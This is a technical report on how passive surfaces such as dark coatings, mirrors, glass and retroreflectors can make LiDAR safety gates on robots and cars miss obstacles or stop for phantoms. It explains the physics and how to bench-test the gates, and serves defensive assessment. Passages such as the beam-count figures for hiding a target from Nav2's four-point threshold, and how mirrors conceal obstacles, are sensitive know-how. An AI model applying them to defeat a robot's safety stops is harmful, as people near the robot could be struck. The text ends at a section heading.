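# Adversarial patches against LiDAR safety gates in robots, and how to test and defend the gates

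## LiDAR returns, safety gates and adversarial patches

LiDAR (light detection and ranging) measures distance with laser light. A LiDAR sensor emits infrared pulses, detects the light that surrounding surfaces reflect, and calculates the distance to each surface from the delay. Driverless cars, warehouse vehicles and many other mobile robots carry these sensors. Each of these machines needs a safety gate, the component that permits, slows or stops motion based on sensor data, and the gate often depends on LiDAR. An adversarial patch is a passive material or surface that someone adds to an object or scene to change the LiDAR's measurements and cause a wrong decision. The patch emits nothing and can only affect the sensor's own light, but this may be enough to remove a real obstacle from the data or add a false one.

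Most of the published experiments used road vehicles and their driving software. Whether the results hold for a warehouse forklift or a pavement delivery robot mostly has to be inferred, and the inference depends a good deal on the robot's type of gate.

### From delay to distance

A pulsed LiDAR starts timing when it fires and stops when light comes back. The light has travelled out and back, so the distance is half the path:

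d = cΔt/2

Here c is the speed of light, about 3 × 10⁸ metres per second, and Δt is the round-trip time. A pulse that returns after 66.7 nanoseconds has travelled 20 metres, so the surface is 10 metres away. A timing error of one nanosecond changes the measured distance by 15 centimetres. This method is called direct time of flight. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024), a survey of physical attacks on LiDAR, describes it as the most common LiDAR technology.

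Each distance measured this way is called a return. The sensor accepts returns only within a short window after each pulse, and *Illusion and Dazzle* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2017) explains that it attributes everything arriving in that window to the latest pulse. The length of the window therefore sets the maximum range. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) gives a window of about 667 nanoseconds, equivalent to a range of 100 metres, for the Velodyne VLP-16, a spinning sensor with 16 lasers that most of the spoofing experiments below used.

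A single LiDAR pulse can produce several returns, because an object may block only part of the beam. *You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2023) lists common spinning sensors from three manufacturers, all of which report only the strongest return by default. Driver software also commonly discards returns from very close to the sensor. Both behaviors are harmless in ordinary use, but an attacker can exploit them.

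The sensor combines the direction of each pulse with the measured distance to locate a point in space. The points from one scan form the point cloud. Each point usually has three coordinates and an intensity, which is the strength of the return. Some sensors correct the intensity for distance and report it as reflectivity. Intensity differs from reflectance, which is the share of incoming light that a surface sends back at the laser's wavelength. A dark cloth has the same reflectance at any distance, but it gives a stronger return at two metres than at twenty.

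A LiDAR pulse that produces no detectable return normally adds no point to the point cloud. Software therefore cannot tell from the point cloud alone whether the space is open or a surface absorbed the pulse or reflected it away from the sensor. This ambiguity causes much of the trouble with passive surfaces, and safety gates differ in how they resolve it.

### Five kinds of safety gate

The oldest and simplest arrangement is the protective field of a safety laser scanner, a LiDAR built and certified to protect people around machinery. An operating manual from SICK, a German sensor manufacturer, describes a typical set-up on a vehicle. An outer warning field triggers a light or a sound when the vehicle approaches a person. If the person does not react and the vehicle keeps coming, the scanner detects an object in the inner protective field and switches its safety outputs off, which stops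 the vehicle. The scanner uses distance measurements to check whether something is inside the field, but does not identify the object.

Manufacturers state the limits of the guarantee. Keyence's *Specs Safety Laser Scanner SZ series* gives a minimum detectable diameter between 30 and 150 millimetres, depending on the setting, for objects with a reflectance of at least 1.8 per cent that move at no more than 1.6 metres per second. In the general scan cycle, the scanner takes between 60 milliseconds (two scans) and 480 milliseconds (sixteen scans) to react. An object moving at 1.6 metres per second travels about 0.77 metres in the longer time. The scanner may still detect a surface darker than 1.8 per cent, but the specification does not cover it. Installation adds further errors. DGUV's *Using laser scanners* (2015), a short note from the German statutory accident insurers, reports that users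 often ignored the extra safety distance that manufacturers prescribe for measurement error, and it lists reflectivity as one of the influences that can cause wrong readings.

A clearance check on an occupancy grid uses a map instead of a fixed field. The grid divides the floor or the space around the robot into cells, and software uses the returns to mark each cell free or occupied, again without identifying objects. The gate then checks whether the cells the robot is about to enter leave enough room. Nav2, an open-source navigation system for mobile robots, keeps such a grid with a cost from 0 to 255 in each cell, and Nav2's *Collision Monitor Node* documents a safety component that can use it. By default, the component treats cells with a cost of 253, 254 or 255 as obstacles. The value 255 means "no information", and the user can stop the component from treating those cells as obstacles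 where a map has large unknown areas.

That switch matters to an assessor because it can determine what the robot does when a surface sends no light back to the sensor and the cells around it stay unknown. The robot stops under the default setting and drives on if the setting is off. The setting makes no difference if the mapping software marks such cells as free. Nav2 advises caution about using the grid here because its monitor normally works on fresh sensor data to keep the reaction time short.

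Emergency braking on a road vehicle usually acts on the output of a detector, a learned model that finds and labels objects in the point cloud. One example is Baidu's Apollo, an open-source driving system that Cao and colleagues analysed in 2019. Apollo first uses a map to remove points outside the road. It sorts the remaining points within 60 metres into a grid of 512 by 512 cells and computes eight features for each cell, including the number of points, their maximum and mean height, the mean intensity and the intensity of the highest point. A neural network turns these features into several scores per cell. Later steps keep the cells whose probability of belonging to an obstacle exceeds 0.5, join them into clusters, drop clusters with low average confidence, draw boxes around the rest and track the boxes from one scan to the next. The prediction and planning modules then decide whether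 to stop, yield or change lane.

Many processing steps separate a LiDAR return from a braking decision. A handful of points may be enough to trigger a car detection, or a hundred may fail to. Because two of the network's eight input features come from intensity, a surface could in principle change the input without moving any points.

A safety filter sits between the robot's controller and its motors. It uses sensor data to check the commanded velocity, then passes the command through or corrects it. More elaborate filters solve an optimisation problem to find the smallest correction that keeps the robot safe. Nav2's monitor uses simple rules to pass the command unchanged, scale it down or set it to a stop. The user draws zones around the robot. The robot stops if at least four points (the default threshold) appear in a stop zone, and slows, by default to half speed, if they appear in a slowdown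 zone. Another mode estimates the time to collision from the current speed and slows the robot to keep that time at two seconds or more. According to Nav2, the monitor runs on an ordinary processor and has no hard real-time safety certification.

The monitor also stops the robot when a sensor has sent nothing new for two seconds. This protects against a dead sensor or a broken cable, but presumably not against a scan that arrives on time with some returns missing.

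Finally, a robot can have a learned monitor that, instead of looking for obstacles, checks whether the point cloud, and perhaps the detector's output, looks trustworthy. If it does not, the robot slows, stops or falls back on another sensor. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) describes CARLO, a similar check designed against laser attacks that uses physical rules instead of learning. For each box that the detector reports, CARLO tests whether the points fit a solid object by measuring how much of the box the laser passed straight through and where the points lie in the wedge of space that the box covers as seen from the sensor. CARLO checks only reported boxes, so it cannot catch an obstacle that the detector misses.

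### Missed obstacles and false stops

A gate can fail in two ways. A missed obstacle is a real object in the robot's way that the gate fails to act on. A false stop occurs when the robot stops or brakes for an obstacle that does not exist, typically because of a phantom (a group of returns or a detected object where nothing stands).

Most settings trade false stops against missed obstacles. If a Nav2 user raises the trigger from four points to twenty, dust and stray returns will stop the robot less often, but a thin or dark obstacle that yields only ten points will no longer stop it. Protective fields involve the same trade-off. DGUV notes that when users leave too little distance between the field and the surroundings, the scanner occasionally detects parts of the surroundings by accident and interrupts the work.

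A false stop can be dangerous on a road. The Register's *Researchers blind autonomous cars by tricking LIDAR* (2017) quotes Shin and colleagues' argument that a car at 60 miles per hour needs 55 metres just to brake, so it has no room to check whether the points ahead are real. It must brake or swerve immediately, which endangers the vehicles around it. Cao and colleagues built two scenarios on this idea in 2019. In one, a phantom obstacle close in front makes a moving car brake hard, which may injure passengers or cause a rear-end collision. In the other, a phantom keeps a car standing at a junction after the light has changed, blocking traffic for as long as the attack lasts. Both attacks produced the intended decision in Apollo's simulator, which the researchers fed with recorded driving data, but they did not make a real car brake. IEEE Spectrum had raised the possibility of keeping a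 car stationary when it reported the first LiDAR spoofing work in 2015.

For slower robots, the case is based on inference. A forklift that stops abruptly may shed its load, and a hospital robot that freezes in a doorway may block people who need to get out. Stops can also lead to harm less directly, because staff who face several unexplained ones a day have a reason to shrink the field or raise the threshold, and either change makes the robot more likely to miss an obstacle.

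Assessors should therefore count phantom obstacles and missed pedestrians separately. The attack success rate is the share of trials in which an attack causes the error defined as success in that study. A rate of 80 per cent describes a different danger when the error is a phantom obstacle than when it is a missed pedestrian, and in neither case is it a collision rate.

### Adversarial examples and what the attacker knows

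The word "adversarial" comes from machine learning. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. Guesmi and Shafique trace the discovery to Szegedy and colleagues, who found that small, carefully chosen changes to an image, often too faint for a person to notice, could make a neural network misclassify it. Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles*, give a general definition. Let f be the system that makes the decision, x the clean input, and g_v(x) the input after the attacker has applied a change v. The change is adversarial if

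f(g_v(x)) ≠ f(x), with D(g_v(x), x) < ε

and if the altered input is still a legitimate signal of its kind. D measures how far the altered input lies from the clean one, and ε caps that distance. Without the cap the definition would be trivial, since anyone can change a decision by destroying the input.

An attacker's change to the physical scene must still work when the sensor captures it from different distances and angles and under different conditions. Modas and his co-authors sort physical attacks into devices that target the sensor, objects with a misleading shape, and patches such as stickers. In their 2020 comparison table, three of the four LiDAR attacks use devices and one uses an object, while all the patch attacks target cameras. This report uses "adversarial patch" more broadly, to include any passive surface or material added to mislead the gate.

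Attackers also differ in what they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including the model's architecture and parameters, and can compute how each change to the input affects the output. Modas and colleagues define a black-box attacker as one who sees only the system's output. Some researchers use the term more narrowly, for an attacker who cannot query the system at all. A grey-box attacker falls in between, for example knowing the architecture but not the parameters. White-box results indicate the worst case, while black-box results are closer to what an outsider could do. A black-box attacker may also build the attack against their own model and hope it transfers, meaning that it works against a model or gate it was not designed for.

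These distinctions apply better to some gates than to others. An adversarial example in the strict sense exploits a learned model, but protective fields and point-counting zones don't use one. A patch can mislead these gates only by physically removing returns from the zone or adding them. What the attacker knows also matters less for these gates. Nav2 publishes its defaults, so an attacker who correctly guesses that a robot still uses them knows nearly as much as a white-box attacker would. In the survey *Safety in Embodied AI*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) separate adversarial attacks, which perturb the input to cause misclassification, from sensor attacks such as spoofing and jamming. A patch on a LiDAR target can belong to either category, because it may fool a detector with physically correct data or deprive a simple gate of the data it needs.

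### Why a printed pattern need not affect LiDAR

Many well-known adversarial patches are printed pictures, such as a patterned sticker that makes a camera-based classifier misread a road sign. The same sticker may not affect a LiDAR. A camera records how much visible light, between about 400 and 700 nanometres, each spot sends back in several colour bands. The LiDAR sensors that Guesmi and Shafique compare in their survey work in the near infrared, between 860 and 905 nanometres, and the survey states that LiDAR captures neither colour nor texture. Two inks that look quite different to a person may have nearly the same reflectance at 905 nanometres, in which case the pattern does not appear in the sensor's data. A flat sticker also hardly changes the measured distance.

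If two inks differ in the infrared, however, the pattern will show up in the intensity values, which a detector like Apollo's reads. Shin and colleagues point out that LiDAR already picks out lane markings and number plates by their reflective surfaces. The reverse case may be harder for an assessor, because two coatings that look identical to the eye can differ sharply at the laser's wavelength, so a visual inspection cannot rule out tampering. For a gate that uses only positions, such as a protective field, intensity matters only when it is so weak that the return disappears.

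### Laser spoofing, 2015 to 2023

The first attacks on LiDAR used laser spoofing, in which the attacker sends light into the sensor to add or remove returns. In 2015 Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues, in *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors*, recorded the pulses of an ibeo LUX 3 sensor and sent them back with a delay, using parts that cost less than 60 dollars. The sensor reported walls that were not there, but only at distances beyond the attacker's device. Two years later Shin and colleagues removed that limit on the VLP-16. Its firing pattern was predictable, so they could send the fake return for a pulse before the sensor fired it, which made fake points appear closer than the spoofer. They also blinded the sensor in one direction with a strong light of its own wavelength. Neither team had shown that a driving system would treat the fake points as an obstacle. Cao and colleagues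 tested this in 2019 and found that copies of the earlier attack, which covered only about 8 degrees of the horizontal view, never produced an obstacle in Apollo. They then used white-box access to search for arrangements of points that the network would accept. Plain optimisation succeeded in 30 per cent of cases, and a combination with global sampling in about 75 per cent. In 2020 Sun and colleagues took 20 traces of this kind that fooled a later version of Apollo and tried them on two other detectors, PointPillars and PointRCNN. None worked. Their own black-box attack worked on all three, in around 80 per cent of cases on average, because the detectors had learned to accept the sparse points of a car half hidden behind another, even when the sparse car was a few metres ahead with nothing in front of it. About 60 points were enough to fake a car that should have produced some 2,000. Both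 Cao's and Sun's teams measured in the laboratory what the laser could do, then counted successes by adding points to recorded scans.

The removal attack of Cao and colleagues in 2023 used fake returns to hide real obstacles. The sensor reports only the strongest return for each pulse, so the laser's fake returns replaced the genuine ones. The software then filtered out the fake returns because they appeared too close to the sensor. The attacker needed no knowledge of the detector, and CARLO did not stop the attack. The attack covered 45 degrees on the VLP-16, and in a trial with a vehicle moving at 5 kilometres per hour it removed 90 per cent of an obstacle's points with a success rate of 92.7 per cent. It caused collisions only in a simulator, under ideal conditions for the attacker.

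These results were measured on detectors, and a simpler gate could produce the opposite results. The fake points that Apollo ignored in 2019 would probably have stopped a robot under Nav2's default rule if at least four of them fell inside the stop zone and within its height limits. An obstacle with 200 points in the zone would still have 20 after 90 per cent were removed, which is more than enough to trigger the same rule. These outcomes are calculated from documented thresholds, and none of these studies tested them.

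### What changes when the attacker uses a surface

A spoofer has to carry an emitter, aim it at a small and often moving sensor, and in most of these attacks synchronize it with the sensor's pulses to within nanoseconds. A patch needs none of this and can stay in place for weeks, affecting every robot that passes. But it gives the attacker less control, because they cannot choose which points it adds, and it works only from positions and angles where it misdirects the sensor's light.

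The more important difference is that a passive surface returns light from the sensor's own pulse. The sensor times that light correctly, even if a mirror has redirected it and the computed position is therefore wrong. Shin and colleagues don't count it as sensor spoofing when somebody fabricates reality, for example by setting off a smoke detector with real smoke, and a passive surface is closer to that case than to an attacker's laser.

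Much of the current work on hardening LiDAR tries to recognise light from other sources. Today's spoofers can flood the receiver with pulses at a far higher rate than the sensor's own, and *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes the result as a nearly random point cloud. Some modern sensors vary the timing of their pulses or give them a recognisable fingerprint, features that manufacturers first added against interference from other LiDARs. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) reports that adaptive spoofers still defeat sensors with timing fingerprints, and proposes a chip that randomises its parameters for each shot, so that the sensor measures distance only with echoes of its own laser. A defence of this kind should be expected to accept the return from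 an adversarial patch, because that return is also an echo of the sensor's own laser and carries the right fingerprint at the right time.

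## Work out how a surface changes the returns

A patch can act only on the sensor's own light, so ordinary optics limits what it can do. An assessor needs to know how much of each pulse the surface sends back, and by what route. For most surfaces, the assessor can work out both with a rough calculation, then use it to decide which measurements are worth making.

### The range equation and the detection threshold

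For a matt surface larger than the laser spot, the power that reaches the receiver is

P = Cρ cos θ / R²

Here ρ is the surface's reflectance, R is its distance from the sensor, and θ is the incidence angle, measured between the beam and a line perpendicular to the surface. C accounts for the sensor's laser power, the size of its receiving lens and its optical losses. *Performance of the three-dimensional laser scanning method to monitor the moisture content* uses the equation in this form. Doubling the distance reduces the returned power to a quarter, and turning a surface 60 degrees from facing the beam directly reduces it to half.

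Some papers divide by R⁴ instead. *Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) starts from that version to model mirror attacks. Both versions are right, but for different targets, and *Dual-Wavelength LiDAR with a Single-Pixel Detector Based on the Time-Stretched Method* derives one from the other. Light spreads out on the way to the target and again on the way back, which gives R⁴ for a target that covers only part of the beam. If the whole spot lands on the target, the target receives all the light at any distance, so only the trip back weakens the signal, which gives R². A beam that spreads by 3 milliradians makes a spot about 3 centimetres wide at 10 metres, so a wall or a person's torso follows R², but a cable or a thin chair leg may not.

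The receiver registers a return only if the signal rises above a threshold. *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars* (Guo, 2025) sets this threshold at five times the standard deviation of the noise, which keeps the chance of a false trigger below 3 in 10 million for each comparison. The maximum range is the distance at which the signal's peak equals the threshold. At that distance, the sensor detects only half of the pulses, because noise pushes the signal below the threshold as often as above it. A surface near its maximum range therefore flickers in the point cloud before it disappears.

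If P_min is the smallest detectable power, the equation gives

R_max = √(Cρ cos θ / P_min)

C and P_min belong to the sensor, so they cancel when an assessor compares two surfaces at the same angle. If a sensor can just detect a target of 80 per cent reflectance at 100 metres, its range for a target of 2 per cent reflectance shrinks by a factor of √(0.02/0.80), or 0.158, to about 16 metres. If the dark target is also turned 60 degrees away from facing the sensor, the range falls to about 11 metres.

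Sixteen metres is still a long way for most slow robots. For the same sensor to miss a surface facing it squarely at 2 metres, the surface would need a reflectance of about 0.03 per cent. But a weak sensor that reaches only 20 metres on the 80 per cent target would miss a 0.8 per cent surface at 2 metres. Low reflectance alone is therefore a much more serious threat to a robot with a short-range scanner than to one with a strong automotive sensor. The safety scanner's specification covers reflectances down to 1.8 per cent. A matt 2 per cent surface meets that limit when it faces the scanner, but when turned 60 degrees away it returns only as much light as a 1 per cent surface seen head-on.

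The factor of one sixth applies when the sensor uses the same threshold for both targets. Outdoors, part of the noise is sunlight that the target reflects into the receiver, and a dark target reflects less. If this were the only noise and the sensor adjusted its threshold to match, range would follow the fourth root of reflectance, and the 2 per cent target would keep about 40 per cent of the bright target's range. For real sensors, the fraction presumably lies between one sixth and 40 per cent.

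Simulators may use a different rule. In *Physical LiDAR Simulation in Real-Time Engine* (2022), the reflectance needed for detection rises linearly with distance, not with its square. Under that rule, the 100-metre sensor above would detect the 2 per cent target only out to 2.5 metres, instead of 16. An assessor who tests dark patches in such a simulator will probably overestimate their effect.

### Matt and absorbing surfaces

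Matt surfaces scatter light in all directions, so some of it nearly always reaches the sensor. *Automotive Lidar Modelling Approach Based on Material Properties and Lidar Capabilities* tested this with calibration targets and a time-of-flight camera. The intensity fell with the cosine of the incidence angle and rose in proportion to reflectance, as the equation predicts. Ordinary materials follow this rule less closely, so the paper also measured their reflectance at different angles.

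An absorbing surface is a matt surface with a low ρ. It dims the returns, and the LiDAR misses any that fall below the threshold. A weak pulse may also cross the threshold slightly later than a strong one, which would make the surface look a little farther away, but the shift cannot be much more than the length of the pulse.

Visible colour is a poor guide to how a surface changes the returns. *An Automotive LiDAR Performance Test Method in Dynamic Driving Conditions* reports a test in which a black car and a white car of the same model were driven away from a sensor at night, out to 100 metres. The white car's intensity was about 10 per cent higher up to 80 metres, yet the two cars gave almost the same number of points at every distance. This is unsurprising given the range equation. If the 10 per cent reflects a real difference in received power, the black car's maximum detection range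 is only about 5 per cent shorter, and most of its surface was well within range anyway.

Other blacks do absorb strongly at 905 nanometres. Jekal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Synthesis of LiDAR-Detectable True Black Core/Shell Nanomaterial and Its Practical Use*, described this as a known weakness of LiDAR and developed a black pigment that reflects near-infrared light.

### Mirror-like surfaces and the position of a phantom

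A mirror reflects light in a single direction, at the same angle at which it arrived. Unless the beam hits the mirror almost head-on, the reflected light travels away from the sensor. If that light hits nothing within range, the mirror leaves the same gap in the point cloud as an absorbing surface. Shadow Hack, an attack on road vehicles, uses reflective or absorbing mats to create such gaps in the returns from the ground.

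If the redirected light hits an object, some of it returns via the mirror and produces a phantom. Suppose the mirror is 8 metres from the sensor and the object is 5 metres from the mirror. The light travels 13 metres out and 13 metres back, which takes about 87 nanoseconds. The sensor calculates distance from half the round trip, and the calculation assumes a straight path, so it places the point 13 metres away in the direction it fired, 5 metres behind the mirror.

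In general, the measured distance is the distance from the sensor to the mirror plus the distance from the mirror to the object. For a flat mirror, the phantom lies at the object's mirror image:

q′ = q − 2[(q − m) · n]n

Here q is the object's true position, m is any point on the mirror, and n is a unit vector perpendicular to the mirror. If the sensor is at (0, 0), the mirror is at (8, 0) and turned 45 degrees, and the object is at (8, 5), the formula places the phantom at (13, 0). The formula applies to each point of the object separately, so a flat mirror can reproduce the whole visible side of an object at its true size, with left and right reversed.

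The geometry predicts real returns well. Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026), in *MirrorGuard*, recorded an indoor scene without a mirror, calculated where the reflected points should fall, and then recorded the scene again with a real mirror. The measured returns around the phantom were a median of 6 centimetres from the nearest calculated point.

The path after the reflection can only add distance, so a phantom never appears closer than the mirror that causes it. If a stop zone starts at the sensor and extends 2 metres ahead, a phantom can appear inside it only if the mirror is inside it too, and the robot should stop for the mirror anyway. The more serious risk for a small robot with a short stop zone is therefore that the mirror hides itself and whatever stands behind it. A phantom has much more room to appear in front of a car that plans its path tens of metres ahead. This follows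 from the geometry and assumes a single reflection.

Part of the beam can miss the edge of a small mirror and may return from something behind it. Yahia and colleagues found that, as their test car approached a mirror, the distance to the phantom varied roughly as the 0.88th power of the distance to the mirror, rather than in proportion to it. They attribute this to light spilling over the edges. However, the path from the mirror to the reflected object also changed as the car moved, so the exponent should not be applied to other sites.

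### Why a mirror dims the return twice

The light that produces a phantom reflects off the mirror twice, once on the way out and once on the way back. If the mirror reflects a share ρ_m each time, the received power is ρ_m² times what the same object would return over a direct path of the same length. A mirror that reflects 90 per cent therefore leaves 81 per cent of the power, and one that reflects 70 per cent leaves 49 per cent. Maximum range depends on the square root of power, so it falls only in proportion to ρ_m, and the 90 per cent mirror reduces it by about a tenth.

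Measured phantoms are much darker than this. In a paper mainly about a filter against mirror attacks, Bouferroum and colleagues examined nine recordings from the experiments of Yahia and colleagues. The phantoms had only 0.14 to 0.17 times the reflectivity of the background at the same range. The square root of these ratios would imply that the mirror reflects about 40 per cent of the light, which is hard to believe of the clean, silver-backed glass in those tests.

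The squared reflectance compares an object seen through the mirror with the same object seen directly, whereas the measured ratio compares the phantom with other surfaces at a similar distance. The measured ratio therefore also depends on the reflectance of the object in the mirror, the angle at which the beam met that object, and any error in the sensor's calibration. If the mirror reflected 85 per cent of the light at each pass, 72 per cent would remain after two passes, and a measured ratio of 0.15 would mean that the object returned about a fifth as much light as those other surfaces. Cars can apparently be that dark to a LiDAR, since even a white car parked at the roadside gave a ratio of only 0.135.

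The measured ratio is also too imprecise to justify its two decimals. The phantom's median reflectivity was 0.01, on a scale where 1 is a perfectly white matt surface. Because 0.01 is the lowest value above zero that the sensor reports, rounding could shift the ratio noticeably. The ratio leaves out returns too weak for the sensor to detect, which would make the phantom look brighter than it was.

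Mixing up the two ratios can make a simulated attack too easy to recognise. In their simulator, Bouferroum and colleagues multiply the reflectivity of the mirrored surface by 0.14, but this number came from a comparison with the background. If the simulated car is already dark, the simulation may count its darkness twice and produce phantoms that are too easy to recognise. To find the mirror's own loss, an assessor should measure the same panel directly and through the mirror, with equal path lengths and equal angles at the panel.

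A mirror can also be visible to the LiDAR. In the same recordings, the mirror boards returned 4.4 to 13.4 times the intensity of their surroundings. The white board behind the mirror tiles may explain part of this, and dust or a bare edge could have a similar effect.

### Glass and other transparent surfaces

When a pulse hits glass, a little of the light scatters back from the surface, some reflects as from a mirror, and the rest passes through and may return from an object on the far side. *Mapping with Reflection* (Zhao, Yang and Schwertfeger, 2020) describes a case in which one pulse produces three returns. The first comes from the glass, the second and strongest from an object on the robot's side that the glass reflects, and the last from an object behind the glass.

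The sensor's return mode determines which of the three returns reach the point cloud. In strongest mode, the default on many spinning sensors, the point cloud contains only the phantom. In last mode, it contains only the object behind the glass. A dual mode that keeps the strongest and last returns includes both but omits the glass that the robot is about to hit. Another dual mode keeps the first and last returns, which would preserve the glass in this example. Li, Zhao and Schwertfeger (2024), in *Detection and Utilization of Reflections in LiDAR Scans Through Plane Optimization*, used a sensor with that mode alongside one that keeps the strongest and last.

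None of these modes helps if the glass returns too little light. Zhao and colleagues found that the intensity peaks where the beam is almost perpendicular to the pane and drops quickly as the beam tilts away from that angle. In one classroom, the robot's sensor was too low for its beam to hit the windows head-on, and the peak was missing. Glass can therefore give no return at one angle, a return in the wrong place at another, and a correct but weak return at a third.

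What counts as an error depends on the task. *Guided Direct Time-of-Flight Lidar Using Stereo Cameras for Enhanced Laser Power Efficiency* describes viewing a person through a glass door, and treats a preference for the first signal peak as a problem because it hid the person. For a gate that must keep a robot from driving into the door, the first peak is the correct one.

These effects are common even without an attacker. In one map that Li and colleagues built from 187 scans of a place with windows and a mirror, 696,138 of the 6,335,959 points (11 per cent) were reflections. An assessor should record how many phantom points a glazed corridor normally produces before blaming a patch for them.

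### Retroreflectors and a saturated receiver

A retroreflector sends light arriving from a wide range of angles back towards its source. Road signs, number plates and safety vests use this effect to stay visible in headlights. They return far more light to a LiDAR than a white wall does, so the problem is too much signal.

The first effect occurs in the detector. Many newer sensors count single photons, and each detector element must switch off for some nanoseconds, called its dead time, after it registers one. Photons that arrive early in a strong pulse therefore block those that follow, which is called pile-up. Pile-up shortens the measured distance and lowers the measured intensity, so a very bright object may look weaker than it is. Engineers can correct for part of this, but *Ghosts in the Point Clouds* (Gump, Henley and colleagues, 2026) reports that one standard method fails at only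 1 to 10 photons per pulse. The sensor that *VisionSIM* (2026) used to record a retroreflective stop sign has a dead time of about 11 nanoseconds, so an element that has just fired will miss light from the same pulse that returns from up to about 1.65 metres farther away.

The second effect is glare. In a sensor whose detectors share one lens, some of the bright return scatters inside the housing and lands on neighbouring detectors. The scattered light arrives at nearly the same time as the original, so it creates points at about the retroreflector's distance but in other directions. These points can form a phantom object or mask the return from a real one. Gump and colleagues give the example of a child beneath a stop sign who disappears in its glare.

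Glare can therefore add points where a mirror cannot. A mirror adds points only in the directions it covers, and only at distances beyond the mirror. A retroreflector beside a protective field could add points inside the field, at the same distance as the retroreflector. Nobody appears to have measured this on a safety gate, and the result would depend heavily on the sensor. Glare is typically several orders of magnitude fainter than the return that causes it, so only extremely bright returns cause a problem. Older spinning sensors were also designed to suppress it. The Velodyne HDL-64E has two groups of 32 detectors behind separate optics and activates only one detector in each group at a time. Finding no glare on such a sensor is therefore weak evidence that a compact solid-state sensor on a delivery robot would be unaffected.

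### How many beams strike a small target

Removing a return matters only if too few others remain. The number of beams on a target depends on its angular size and the angle between neighbouring beams. For example, one ring of the HDL-32E that Zhao and colleagues used behaves like a single-line scanner and takes a measurement every 2.79 milliradians. The 128-channel Ouster OS1 in the mirror recordings has 131,072 cells per scan, or 1,024 per row, which gives a horizontal step of 0.35 degrees (6.1 milliradians). The calculation assumes the same step vertically.

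For a flat target 20 centimetres wide and 20 centimetres high that faces the sensor, the average number of beams per scan is:

| Distance | Single-line scanner | 128-channel sensor |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2 m | 36 | 265 |
| 5 m | 14 | 42 |
| 10 m | 7 | 11 |
| 20 m | 4 | 3 |
| 40 m | 2 | 1 |

The beam count is inversely proportional to distance on the single-line scanner and to the square of distance on the 128-channel sensor. At 20 metres the single-line scanner puts more beams on the target, provided that its scan plane crosses the target. A target entirely above or below that plane gets no beams at any distance. The real count also varies by about one beam at each edge, and turning the target sideways reduces its apparent width.

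Under Nav2's default threshold of four points, a patch must leave at most three returns. By these figures, that means removing about 92 per cent of the returns at 2 metres on the single-line scanner and 99 per cent on the other. At 5 metres the shares drop to about 79 and 93 per cent. A material that removes 80 per cent of the returns at every distance could therefore hide this target from the single-line robot at 5 metres, but the robot would probably still detect it at 2. Whether 2 metres is enough to stop in depends on the robot's speed and brakes.

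### Measuring a material on the bench

The assessor should use the same model of sensor as the robot, with the firmware and return mode it uses in service. If that is not possible, the substitute must at least work at the same wavelength. *Dual‐Function Ceramic Pigments for Energy‐Efficient and Secure Autonomous Vehicles*, for example, tested a coating at 940 nanometres and at distances of 75 and 90 centimetres. Its set-up, with a fixed sensor and a sample that can be moved and turned, is worth copying, but its results may not hold at 905 nanometres or at 10 metres.

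Testers should first measure a matt reference panel of known reflectance, the same size as the sample. This shows how many beams reach the panel's position and what distance the sensor reports for it. It also checks the set-up, since the intensity of the panel's returns should fall with the cosine of the angle of incidence. If it doesn't, either the alignment is wrong or the sensor has already corrected the intensity.

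The sample then replaces the panel at each combination of distance and angle. *Performance of the three-dimensional laser scanning method to monitor the moisture content* used distances of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 metres and turned its specimens from 0 to 80 degrees in steps of 10, for a total of 45 positions. This is a sensible starting grid for an indoor robot if it also includes the distance to the edge of the robot's stop zone. Mirrors and glass need finer steps near 0 degrees, because a strong return there can disappear with a small turn. Recording for 10 seconds at each position gives about 100 scans if the sensor runs at 10 scans per second.

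Each beam that struck the reference panel now gives a return at the correct distance, a return only at a wrong distance, or no return. The assessor should report the last two shares separately, because a gate can respond to them in opposite ways. For example, 42 beams striking the panel in each of 100 scans make 4,200 beams. If 3,780 of them give a return at the correct distance, 210 only at a wrong distance and 210 none, the sample has moved 5 per cent of the returns and removed another 5 per cent. The assessor must count beams rather than returns, because in a dual-return mode one beam can produce two returns. For returns near the surface, the median and spread of the range error (measured distance minus true distance) are also worth recording.

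The series is worth repeating in every return mode the robot might use. The recording should capture the whole scan, not just the sample, and include a run with the sample covered. Glare from a retroreflector appears outside the sample's outline, and only a comparison of the runs with and without the cover will reveal it.

Several mistakes can spoil the measurement:

- The sample is smaller than the laser spot, or the count includes beams at its edges. Part of the light then comes from the stand or the wall behind, and the range equation no longer applies in its simple form.
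- The assessor compares raw intensities from different positions. *A Review of LIDAR Radiometric Processing* gives the usual correction, which multiplies the intensity by R²/(R_ref² cos θ), where R_ref is a chosen reference distance. Applying it to a reflectivity that the sensor has already corrected for distance introduces a new error.
- The intensity of a very bright sample serves as a measure of its reflectance. Pile-up can make that figure too low.
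- The sample is dry and flat on the bench but wet, dusty or creased in use. Sunlight can also change the result, since it raises the noise against which the sensor must detect the return.
- Many scans of a motionless sample pass for independent trials. The same beams strike nearly the same spots each time, so small shifts of the sample between recordings give a better idea of the variation.
- A mirror or a sheet of glass faces an empty room. The sensor then records lost returns, whereas the same sample opposite a wall would produce a phantom. Both arrangements belong in the test, with a note of what stood in front of the sample and behind it.

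## Test the gate with shaped and placed objects

An object made of ordinary matt material can pass every bench measurement and still mislead a safety gate. If the gate relies on a detector, its decision depends on both the number of returns and their arrangement, which depends on the object's shape. Some researchers have computed shapes that a detector fails to report. Others have placed everyday objects at computed positions around the obstacle they wanted to hide. The physical trials recorded what a model detected but did not record whether a vehicle braked.

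### Optimising a shape through a simulator

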